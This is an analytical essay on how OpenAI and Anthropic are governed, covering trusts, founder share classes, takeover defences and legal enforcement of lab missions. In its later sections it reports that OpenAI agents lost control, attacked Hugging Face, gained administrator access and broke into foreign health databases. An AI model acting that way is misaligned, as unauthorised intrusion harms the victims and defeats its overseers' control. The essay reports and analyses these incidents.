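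OpenAI has some good reasons to withhold details. An account of why the committee delayed a model might reveal an exploitable weakness to criminals or an unreleased product to competitors. Directors might also speak less freely if they expected their disagreements to become public. But OpenAI could disclose, for example, that the committee had delayed a model for three weeks because a safety test was incomplete, without revealing anything an attacker could use.

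## How do Anthropic's trust and founders share control?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects four of the company's seven directors. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a majority in most other stockholder votes, and they may be able to override the trust if enough employees support them. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar role to the trust's, but it appoints all of OpenAI's directors. Outside investors cannot outvote either body. Paul Christiano, one of the trust's first trustees, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026.

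### Why the founders chose a trust

The founders left OpenAI in 2020, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, and started Anthropic the next year. They had seen OpenAI's nonprofit take on investors through a capped-profit company and could have copied that arrangement. Anthropic's public account of the trust doesn't mention OpenAI, so it is unclear how much that experience influenced them.

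In that account, Anthropic says ordinary directors are under pressure to favour stockholders' financial interests, because stockholders elect them and can sue them, and companies often pay them in shares. Unlike customers and suppliers, who can bargain with a company, the general public cannot charge an AI lab for the risk it creates. PBC status allows directors to consider the public, but it doesn't make them answer to anyone who represents it. Anthropic wanted the trust to be "a different kind of stockholder", one that would represent the public and hold directors accountable.

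The founders also wanted to make money for investors. John Morley, a law professor at Yale, and the lawyers David Berger and Amy Simmerman were Anthropic's outside counsel and designed the trust. They explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the founders thought Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. A nonprofit has no shares to sell. With a trust, Anthropic could raise money like any other company and still give outsiders a say in who sits on its board.

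Anthropic's trustees must make sure that the company balances its mission with stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people it affects. This duty is less demanding than the one OpenAI's nonprofit directors had in 2019, when the mission came before investors' returns in every decision. Under a duty to balance, a trustee would have trouble justifying a decision to give up most of Anthropic's revenue for a small gain in safety.

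The design is older than the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023. Anthropic wrote an early version, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the documents for its first large funding round in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime Anthropic asked lawyers to look for weaknesses in the plan.

### Who the trustees are

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a purpose trust under Delaware law, and its purpose matches the public benefit in Anthropic's charter. It has seats for five voting trustees, who cannot have a financial interest in the company. A Delaware trust institution handles a few administrative tasks so that the state's law and courts apply.

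Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Besides Christiano, they were Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute; Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, a development charity; and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US. Christiano was the only one who led an AI safety organization.

Trustees now choose new trustees by majority vote. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, Zinner reports. They must give a committee of Anthropic's board advance notice of an appointment. Under the original agreement, they also had to consult the directors and the chief executive but did not need their consent.

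The lawyers present the short terms as a way for trustees to re-evaluate one another often. Short terms also give a majority of trustees a lot of power over the others. If the same voting rule applies to renewals, three trustees who agree can replace the other two within a year.

The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources that are reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse for certain reasons, such as to protect confidential customer information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. A trustee who doubted the safety tests on a new model could request the results, and would have good grounds to complain if the company withheld them.

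The trust has not always had its full five trustees. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and for some time the remaining three trustees replaced neither. One place was vacant again when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November 2026. With four trustees, a two-two split would block any decision that needs a majority.

### How the trust gained its majority

Anthropic created a special class of stock, Class T, for the trust in 2023. It allowed the trust to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. The certificate of incorporation set the last increase for 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic argued that a young company works best with few people involved in its decisions, and that a gradual start would let it correct mistakes in an untested structure.

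Investors also got a director of their own. Under the March 2025 version of the certificate, certain matters listed in a separate agreement with investors could require approval from either the investors' director or at least 61% of all directors. Three directors out of five is 60%, so the trust's three could not have approved those matters by themselves. This rule applied only while preferred stockholders could elect a director.

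According to Zinner, Anthropic's trust has had the right to elect four of the company's seven directors since February 2026, but one of those four seats requires additional approval. Without that approval, the trust could fill only three seats, one short of a majority.

The trust can remove the directors it elects, but it cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. If the trustees lost confidence in Dario Amodei but all four of their directors still supported him, the trustees would have to replace those four, and the new directors would have to outvote the other three. The trustees could replace their directors without any investor's permission, but they would have to find four people willing to take over the board of a company in crisis.

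### The claim that the trust was powerless

When Anthropic announced the trust, it disclosed that stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent if "sufficiently large supermajorities" agreed, but it did not say how large. AI Lab Watch, a website that follows AI companies' safety practices, suggested that the trust might therefore be powerless. If Amazon and Google held enough voting stock, for example, they might have been able to abolish it together.

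The writer then obtained the company's charter from the State of Delaware and published the relevant clause in *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* (2024). Reports about the trust often mention thresholds of 75% and 85%. Both figures are in the certificate, but they belong to different votes. Stockholders could change the trust's rights if either of these conditions was met:

- Holders of 85% of the general voting power agreed, leaving out the trust's own stock.
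- Holders of 75% of the founders' voting stock, 50% of the Series A preferred stock (from the first large funding round) and 75% of the other voting preferred stock all agreed.

The founders had a strong position under both. If the seven owned roughly equal amounts of stock, as they did in 2026, the vote by separate groups needed six of them, because five held only 71% of the founders' stock. Just before the listing, the founders together owned about a quarter of Class A stock. With a similar share of the votes, they could also have stopped anyone else from reaching 85%.

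The certificate left non-voting preferred stock out of both counts. Since Amazon and Google do not hold voting shares, they could not have overridden the trust, however much they invested. This rules out the most worrying version of the charge, but it also left the founders, whom the trust was supposed to supervise, best placed to override it.

*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* also required at least 75% of the directors to approve a charter amendment affecting the trust, which meant four votes on a board of five. Once the trust had elected three of the five directors, at least two of them would have had to support an amendment that weakened the trust.

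The writer still thought that all the original concerns stood in some form, because Anthropic had not published the Trust Agreement, the separate document that governs the trustees and might have contained an easier way to change the trust. Morley and colleagues write that the agreement and the certificate used the same amendment process, which makes an easier way less likely, but they were describing their own work for a client.

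Anthropic had defended the override in advance, calling the trust an experiment and saying that such arrangements are rarely right at the first attempt. It said the required majorities would rise as the trust gained power and the company gained experience. That is a reasonable case for some kind of override, since five badly chosen trustees could do a lot of damage. But it is not a case for giving the override to stockholders rather than to, say, a court or another independent body.

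### The shares after the listing

The public bought 980 million shares at $83 each, and trading began on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. According to Anthropic (2026), the company sold about 956 million of them and existing stockholders sold the rest. The listing came with a new share structure. There are five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, put it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out their rights:

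| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F | Founder LLC, which holds a single share | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |
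| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |

The general vote elects the other three directors and decides most questions that go to stockholders. The trust's share has no vote on those questions, and the founders' share has no vote on who fills the trust's four seats.

Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because the trust can elect most of the board. That status exempts a company from some of the exchange's requirements on independent directors.

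The founders' special share gave Anthropic's leaders extra votes for the first time, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, which reported the plan before the company published its prospectus. Zinner writes that the listing increased the founders' voting power without replacing the trust's majority on the board. Without the extra votes, the founders might have lost control of the general vote, because they own only about 22% of Class A stock after the offering.

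### How the founders cast their vote

Founder LLC is a limited liability company whose members are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that the weight of Founder LLC's share adjusts before each ballot so that it always carries 50.1% of the votes. If the Class A shares had 1,000 votes between them, the founders' share would have 1,004. If Anthropic then issued another 1,000 Class A shares, the founders' share would rise to 2,008 votes, so new investors can't dilute it.

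Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides how the LLC votes its share, though some decisions need more. Dario Amodei therefore needs at least three of the other six founders to agree before he can use the 50.1%. This gives him less personal power than a founder who holds a company's special shares alone. The Straits Times contrasts Anthropic with SpaceX, whose listing concentrated power in Elon Musk.

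If the founders cannot reach a majority, their special votes are generally divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose one founder has left and the other six split evenly over a merger. If 70% of the Class A votes favour the merger, 70% of the founders' special votes also count in favour, and it passes. If the founders deadlock, the other stockholders therefore decide. According to Libnanews, this depends on a quorum.

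The founders can also vote their own Class A shares as they like. After the offering, these shares give each founder about 1.6% of the total voting power, according to Financial Express. That is about 11.2% for all seven, so with Founder LLC's 50.1% they can cast about 61.3% of the general vote, leaving about 38.7% for everyone else.

The founders do not have to keep large holdings of Anthropic stock to keep control. Each founder sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering, worth about $280 million at the offer price, and this did not affect Founder LLC's vote. A founder could sell nearly all their shares and still have one of seven votes over a majority of the company. This could make the founders less greedy when they vote, because they would gain little from a higher share price. But they would also lose little if a bad decision made the price fall, which removes an ordinary check on their decisions.

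If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the special share without paying for it. But three founders are enough to avoid this, and two of those three could presumably direct 50.1% of the vote. The share can also end in other ways, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC.

Class A stockholders would then elect the three directors outside the trust's control and decide general questions alone. The trust would keep its right to choose the majority of directors as long as the Class T share existed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders leave. This slightly overstates the trust's role, because trustees choose directors and do not manage the company, but the trust would no longer face a group of founders with a permanent majority of the other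 votes.

### What would happen in a takeover bid

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the structure could make an unwanted merger or tender offer (an offer to buy shares directly from stockholders) more difficult, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November. Suppose a large technology company then offers $150 a share and wants to release Anthropic's next model six months earlier than planned.

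The bidder might first propose a merger. The board has to approve a merger before stockholders vote on it, and the trust elects four of the seven directors. The board could refuse even at that price, because the directors of a public benefit corporation do not have to sell to the highest bidder.

The bidder could instead make a tender offer for every Class A share that the founders do not own. Buying them all would be very expensive and would give the bidder 38.7% of the general vote. It would still get no board seats, because Founder LLC could elect all three directors whom the trust does not elect.

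Buying Amazon's and Google's shares would help a bidder only slightly. Class N stock generally converts to Class A when an unrelated buyer acquires it, so the bidder would gain votes that the two firms never had. The added voting shares would dilute the founders' personal holdings and raise the bidder's share of the vote to roughly 42%. That share could not pass 49.9% while Founder LLC kept its own.

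The bidder might then try to win over the founders. At $150 a share, Dario Amodei's holding of about 237 million shares would be worth about $14.5 billion more than at the market price. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which would leave him about $2.9 billion of that gain. If four founders agreed to help, they could direct Founder LLC's votes and elect three directors who favour the bid, but the trust's four directors could still refuse it.

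Persuading the trust alone would not be enough either. The trustees could elect four directors who would approve a merger, but Founder LLC could then reject it in the stockholder vote. Assuming that the bidder has already bought the other Class A shares, its position would look like this:

| Who supports the bidder | Seats its supporters could fill | Can it complete a merger? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the founders nor the trust | None | No |
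| A majority of the founders | Three | No, the trust's directors can refuse |
| The trust | Four | No, the founders can vote it down |
| Both | All seven | Yes, if the founders meet any higher threshold in Founder LLC |

Outside buyers therefore face two vetoes and can use money to directly influence only one of them, because the trustees own no stake to sell. A bidder could still argue to the trustees that Anthropic would run out of money without a richer parent company, or that the bidder would take more care with safety. Trustees who believed either argument could support the sale in good conscience.

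This protection is much stronger than what DeepMind had in 2014, when its founders relied on the buyer's promises. Its main weakness is that Anthropic's founders may be able to remove the trust's veto.

### Can the founders remove the trust?

After reading Anthropic's first filing in October, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Libnanews, which examined the final prospectus, reports only that the Class T share has separate conditions for amendment. Neither account specifies the majority required or mentions any role for public investors.

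Mowshowitz's conclusion is consistent with the new Class E stock. Employees other than the founders receive this stock, which has no economic value and lets them vote only on limited matters. Voting on the trust's future would be an obvious use for it.

If he is right, the listing changed who can override the trust. Before then, the founders needed investors to agree, either as part of an 85% majority or through the preferred stock. Now they would need employees to agree. This protects the trust from investors who want faster growth, but less so from Anthropic's own management, because the founders run the company and the employees work for them.

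The revolt at OpenAI in 2023 shows that employees may well side with a company's leaders against those who oversee them. Nearly all of the staff, who had no votes, threatened to resign. Anthropic's employees might have a formal vote in a similar dispute and would not need to make such a threat.

Suppose the trustees replaced four directors to stop a model that the founders considered safe. The founders could tell employees that a few outsiders were putting the company at risk. Employees with most of their savings in Anthropic stock would have a financial reason to agree, and many would also trust the founders more than trustees they had never met. So the override would probably be easiest to use right after the trust's most serious intervention.

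Employees could also protect the trust. Many people join Anthropic because they worry about AI safety, and they might vote against a founder who wanted to abolish the trust to speed up a release. This safeguard depends on who works at the company, which could change a lot as Anthropic hires thousands of people for sales and engineering. To abolish the trust, the founders would also have to agree among themselves.

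The board might offer the trust some protection. If overriding the trust required a charter amendment, the board would have to propose it, and the three directors whom the founders can elect would need the support of at least one of the trust's four directors. The trustees could replace a director who seemed ready to give that support. This protection might not apply if the founders and employees could act under the Trust Agreement instead.

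OpenAI's arrangement is stronger in this respect, because no group of OpenAI stockholders can take away the Foundation's right to appoint directors without the Foundation's consent. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. Anthropic's trustees are separate from its directors, so they would not be voting on their own seats if they replaced a majority of the board.

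Anthropic declined to comment when Reuters asked about the founders' new share. In the filing, the company described the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". OpenAI's other founders refused in 2017 to rely on Musk's good intentions, and the same objection applies to Anthropic's founders, even though they have a long record of working on AI safety and have stayed together for more than five years.

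### What the trustees have influenced

So far, the trust has most clearly influenced who sits on the board. In 2025, for example, it appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, who is now Anthropic's lead independent director. He has run a large public company but is not known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

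Directors, including those the trust elects, also do not have to meet the trustees' standard of financial independence. Hastings holds 9,410 Anthropic shares through stock awards, worth about $780,000 at the offer price. Financial Express reported that a charitable fund he established expressed non-binding interest in buying up to $300 million of stock in the offering. These interests are small compared with the founders' and do not show that he would put the share price before safety.

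Evidence that the trust has influenced particular decisions is much weaker. When Anthropic announced a change of trustees, it included a statement from Robinson, one of those leaving. He praised the commitment of Anthropic's leaders and trustees to safety and public benefit, and said it had endured as the company grew. His opinion has some value because he saw the company from the inside, but departing trustees rarely criticize a company in its own announcement. In his published remarks, he did not name a model that the trust delayed or a policy that it changed.

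Anthropic wanted trustees to concentrate on extreme risks and did not expect them to intervene in everyday decisions. For example, trustees could make sure that the company's leaders had incentives to test future models for catastrophic dangers before releasing them. They could do this in private conversations with directors, without outsiders knowing. As far as is publicly known, the trust has never removed a director or used its votes to stop a release, so the founders and employees have never had to decide whether they would accept such a decision.

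## Who can enforce a lab's stated mission?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written a mission into their founding documents, but very few people can ask a court to enforce it. State attorneys general are the main enforcers for nonprofits, while stockholders with a large enough stake have that role for public benefit corporations (PBCs). Outsiders who might be harmed if a lab ignored its mission generally cannot sue to enforce it.

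### Nonprofits

A nonprofit has no stockholders to sue its directors, so state officials supervise it. An attorney general can demand documents, negotiate changes and go to court over misused assets. OpenAI incorporated its nonprofit in Delaware and registered it in California, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2025), so it answers to officials in both states.

The public can ask these officials to act but cannot force them to. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* describes a petition in which more than fifty organizations urged California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to halt OpenAI's restructuring. They cited California cases under which a charity must use all its assets for charitable purposes and the attorney general must make sure that it does.

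Leaving enforcement to one official avoids conflicting lawsuits. OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, and if every beneficiary could sue, one person might demand that OpenAI withhold a model while another demanded that it release the same model for free. Donors usually can't sue either, because they give up their say over the money when they donate it. The main exceptions are donors who kept a contractual right or gave the money on trust for a specific purpose.

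California law also lets a charity's directors and officers sue over misused assets, and the attorney general can authorize an outsider to sue. In principle, a Foundation director such as Zico Kolter could sue his colleagues, although a judge might apply Delaware's rules instead.

In May 2026 a coalition of more than fifty groups asked Bonta to revisit his 2025 agreement with OpenAI, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The coalition's letter also called OpenAI leaders' personal stakes in the chip company Cerebras "evidence of self-dealing", ArcaMax reported. There is no public sign that Bonta reopened the agreement.

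### Public benefit corporations

To win a lawsuit over how the directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) balance profit against the mission and other interests, a stockholder would have to show that the directors were badly informed, had a conflict of interest, or made a choice that no sensible person would approve. A director's ownership of the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict.

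Suppose a lab's directors read a report that a new model might help criminals attack hospitals, discuss it for two days and release the model with extra monitoring. A court would probably not intervene, even if the judge would have delayed the release. Unless the company's charter provides otherwise, a director who gets the balance wrong has not acted in bad faith or disloyally. Most Delaware companies' charters protect directors from paying damages for lesser mistakes, so a stockholder who won a lawsuit might get a court order but no money.

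Delaware also requires the stockholders who bring these lawsuits to together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough, even if they make up less than 2% of the total.

OpenAI is not listed, so shareholders would need 2% of its stock to sue over its mission. That stake would cost $25 billion at its early November valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anthropic is listed, so its shareholders would need only about 22,500 shares, worth about $2 million at the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November. A hundred people with $20,000 of stock each could sue together. Listing a company on the stock market therefore makes its mission easier to enforce in court, even though it also brings in more investors who want profits.

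The threshold depends on owning shares, not on votes, so Amazon and Google can meet it at Anthropic with their non-voting stock. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust probably can't, because it owns a single share with no economic value. Trustees who thought the directors were neglecting the mission would have to replace those directors.

Stockholders can use the same law to argue that a board is too careful. An investor who lost money because Anthropic delayed a model could claim that the directors gave too little weight to stockholders' financial interests. That claim would be hard to win, but investors have a stronger financial reason to bring it than to complain about a rushed release.

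Delaware's public benefit corporation statute does not give the people a company affects the right to sue to enforce its mission. Directors must consider these people but owe them no duty. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the lab for the damage under ordinary law, but not for breaking its promise to benefit humanity. The statute also gives the attorney general no special role, so Anthropic, which has no nonprofit parent, has no charity regulator.

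Stockholders also get little information about how the board balances competing interests. A PBC must report to them on its public benefit at least once every two years, but it has to publish the report only if its charter requires it. Stockholders with a proper reason can ask to inspect some company records, such as board minutes.

The minimum stake shareholders need to sue might not apply to a lawsuit over OpenAI's rule that its mission comes first on safety and security, because that rule replaces the duty to balance competing interests. No court is known to have decided the question.

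According to the lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust, the company can sue the trustees to enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company's equity for long enough. The trust is supposed to represent the public, but members of the public cannot sue the trustees for doing it badly.

### How a company can drop its benefit status

A Delaware public benefit corporation can drop that status through an ordinary charter amendment. Before 2020, this required the approval of two-thirds of the voting stock. After the change, its directors no longer have a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests with the public benefit, so stockholders can't sue to enforce that duty.

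At Anthropic, directors the trust elects could refuse to propose the change, and the founders could vote it down. At OpenAI, the Foundation's power to choose the board should give similar protection. These safeguards come from the companies' share structures, and a public benefit corporation without them depends on whoever holds most of the votes.

xAI, which Elon Musk founded as a benefit corporation in Nevada, had no comparable outside body that is publicly known. It had given up that status by May 2024, about a year before CNBC reported the change, so in the meantime outsiders could easily have assumed that xAI's directors still had a duty to the public. Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission in the same year that his own company gave up its legal commitment to one.

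### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued as a donor, claiming that one of the exceptions applied to him. He argued that he had given OpenAI about $38 million on the understanding that it would remain a charity. According to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026), the court therefore had to consider whether his early communications with Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had created a charitable trust. If so, it also had to consider whether the two men had broken that trust by ending the nonprofit board's sole control of the business.

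The case was once much broader. The *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) lists claims numbered up to 21, including antitrust violations, false advertising and racketeering. Musk had also named Bonta as a defendant. Bonta asked to be dismissed, partly because the Eleventh Amendment limits lawsuits against states in federal court (MLex, *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit*, 2025).

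The jury had three claims before it by the end of the trial. Musk accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and of unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness they should give back. He accused Microsoft of helping them breach the trust.

Musk asked the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and to award $150 billion to a charitable trust. His expert attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times what he had given. If the judge had granted even part of this, she might have had to decide who owned one of the world's most valuable companies.

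The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and begun selling the Picassos. The defendants replied that Musk had wanted control himself and had sued only after OpenAI succeeded and he started a competitor.

The outcome depended on when Musk could first have sued. He filed the federal case in August 2024, and the time limit for a breach of charitable trust is three years. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates as August 2021 for that claim, August 2022 for unjust enrichment and November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft, which he added later.

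OpenAI argued that Musk sued too late because his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk said the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. He claimed that this investment removed the cap on investors' profits, although OpenAI formally abolished the cap only in 2025. The Daily Journal reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to end the case on timing grounds before the trial because the two sides disagreed about the facts.

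On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have reached a different conclusion, but she accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims. She said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot". When the verdict came in, she was already hearing evidence on what OpenAI might have to pay.

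Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed a charitable trust. The jury found that Musk sued too late, rejecting his account of when he could have sued. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict "substantive" and not technical, which fairly describes the jury's finding about Musk's conduct. But the suit could have been late whether or not OpenAI had breached the trust.

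Musk promised to appeal the May verdict to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, but no ruling on it had become public by late November. The appeal that International Business Times Australia reported in July was in a separate case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. Appeals courts usually defer to findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers suggested that this would make an appeal difficult. Even if Musk won, the court would probably order more proceedings about OpenAI's conduct rather than find that it broke a trust.

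Murray and Andhov (2026) concluded in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* that the case showed how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's rules. The time limit for suing is particularly awkward when a lab changes gradually, as OpenAI did between 2019 and 2025. A donor who sued in 2019 might have been told that the nonprofit was still in charge and nothing had gone wrong, but waiting for clearer proof could mean missing the deadline.

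The lawsuit was still useful to outsiders because it made OpenAI's leaders testify under oath about matters such as the Safety and Security Committee's requests for delays.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains his two claims.

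The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it develops and tests models, and let its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it harms or endangers a considerable number of people. The state argues that the possible harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

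Neither claim is for breach of the 2025 restructuring agreements or of a charitable trust. Bonta therefore doesn't have to show that OpenAI's directors put profit before the mission, and he could bring the same kind of case against a lab with no nonprofit. But a victory would not settle whether the Foundation had met its obligations under those agreements.

California Attorney General Bonta blames the attack on a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". In the complaint, he alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it trains and experiments with models, broke its own internal policies, and kept testing despite evidence that its defences were too weak. He also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI and broke into foreign government databases containing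 sensitive health information.

California Attorney General Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. His office served a subpoena at the end of September, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

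OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out his company. He denied that OpenAI had stonewalled, saying it had briefed Bonta's office several times and had not identified another incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Detrow and Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). No court has ruled on either claim.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the changes would mean monitoring systems and secure testing environments. He also wants OpenAI to return money it acquired through unfair practices, give up the profits from those practices, and pay up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

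The penalty would depend on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 of the losses of control that OpenAI has admitted as one violation each per defendant, the total would be $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. But if it counted every customer who relied on a misleading statement about safety, each defendant could owe $2.5 billion for a million customers. Part of that would come from the Foundation's charitable funds, which Bonta is also supposed to protect.

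The order to change its practices could therefore matter more than the fine. It would bind OpenAI whether or not its directors agreed, and a judge could punish the company for ignoring it. But judges are not experts in AI testing, and they would have to write rules that still made sense when OpenAI's next models worked differently.

### What each enforcer can do

The main enforcers differ in what they can sue over, what they can learn and what they can get from a court:

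| Who | What they can sue over | What they can see | What they can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Misuse of charitable assets, unfair business practices, public nuisance | Documents they subpoena, and more once a lawsuit begins | Orders, penalties and negotiated conditions |
| Donor to a nonprofit | A broken contract or trust, if the gift created one | Little before a lawsuit | Orders, or money for the charity |
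| Stockholder in a PBC | The directors' balancing, with a large enough stake | Benefit reports and some company records | Orders, but rarely damages |
| Person whom a lab harms | Their own injury, but not the mission | Little before a lawsuit | Compensation |

Investors in a listed lab can also sue under federal securities law, whatever the size of their stake. They could do so if Anthropic, for example, misled them about its safety practices and the share price fell when the truth came out. They would be suing over their own losses, though, and would have no such claim over a dangerous practice that the company had honestly disclosed.

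In the California case, the evidence may be more valuable than the penalties. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Rachael Myrow that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. It could show, for example, who saw the warnings before the attack and whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee. A settlement before trial could keep much of this from the public.

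### Are public officials better placed than investors?

The best argument for leaving enforcement to public officials is that they don't make money when a lab releases a model early. An investor who owns $2 million of stock may care about safety but still has a financial reason to stay quiet about a profitable risk. Officials can also act for people who own nothing in the company, and they can demand documents before they sue.

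State attorneys general have a mixed record on timing. Bonta sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and a final court order could take much longer. By then OpenAI will probably have replaced the models involved. The federal investigation of the industry could also take years, according to Detrow and Myrow. But Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, won conditions on OpenAI's restructuring before the company completed it.

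State attorneys general had leverage over OpenAI's restructuring because the company needed them not to object, so they could ask for changes and wait. OpenAI does not need their approval to run a test or release a model, and they may learn that something went wrong only from the victim. They are therefore much better at supervising changes to a lab's structure than at supervising its daily safety decisions.

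The worry about politics is also reasonable, because California voters elect their attorney general, who could gain support by suing an unpopular company or lose it by driving away a rich one. The Los Angeles Times reported that California had attracted $366 billion of industry-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The concessions that the California Attorney General announced in 2025 included a commitment by OpenAI to stay in California, which was good for the state's economy but did little for the mission.

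None of this proves that politics decided what Bonta did. He sued OpenAI despite its importance to the state's budget, which is some evidence that he wasn't too dependent on the company to act. Pusateri's complaint that the state singled out OpenAI is stronger, because agents from other labs have broken into outside systems too. But about 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, so a prosecutor who cared only about public safety might also have started with OpenAI.

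Having several states involved reduces the risk that one official will be too lenient. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack, and at least eight had already sued it over alleged harm from ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's Office, for example, accuses OpenAI and Altman of putting speed and commercial gain before users' safety. These states can enforce their own consumer laws, but California and Delaware still have the main authority over OpenAI's charitable mission. If the attorneys general of both states decided not to act, a private challenger would first have to persuade a judge that they had the right to sue.

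## Do these structures change safety decisions?

Attorneys general and stockholders mostly go to court after a lab has made its decision. Nonprofit control, trusts and benefit status are supposed to work earlier, by making a lab more willing to give up money for safety. Outsiders rarely see how labs weigh money against safety, so most of the evidence is indirect.

### How a takeover can end a mission

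*Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) describes "amoral drift". A company that gives up profit for a purpose has a lower market value than it would have without that purpose. A buyer can therefore pay more than the market price, drop the purpose and still make money.

Their numbers fit an AI lab well. Suppose a lab has a million shares, each worth $100, and tests every model for six months. Without the tests, each share would be worth $150, but accidents would do $60 of damage per share to other people. Stockholders would gain $50 a share from skipping the tests, which is less than everyone else would lose, so the tests are worth having.

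A bidder now offers $120 to anyone who will sell, and announces that if it wins a majority it will force out the remaining stockholders at $110. A small stockholder has these choices:

| | If she sells | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The bid fails | $120, and she can buy the share back for about $100 | A share worth $100 |
| The bid succeeds | $120 | $110 |

A stockholder makes more money by selling in both cases. She may care about accidents, but her few shares will almost certainly not decide the outcome, so she doesn't feel responsible for it. The other stockholders reason the same way, so the bidder gets the lab for at most $120 million, ends the tests and owns something worth $150 million. The same stockholders might have rejected the bid in a vote, because a stockholder who imagines casting the deciding vote has to weigh her $20 gain against $60 of harm.

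A trust that elects the board would stop this bid. The bidder could still buy every share at $120 each, but the trust's directors would keep the tests, so the shares would still be worth $100 each and the bidder would lose $20 million. A veto over the sale would have the same effect, provided its holder can't be tempted by the price.

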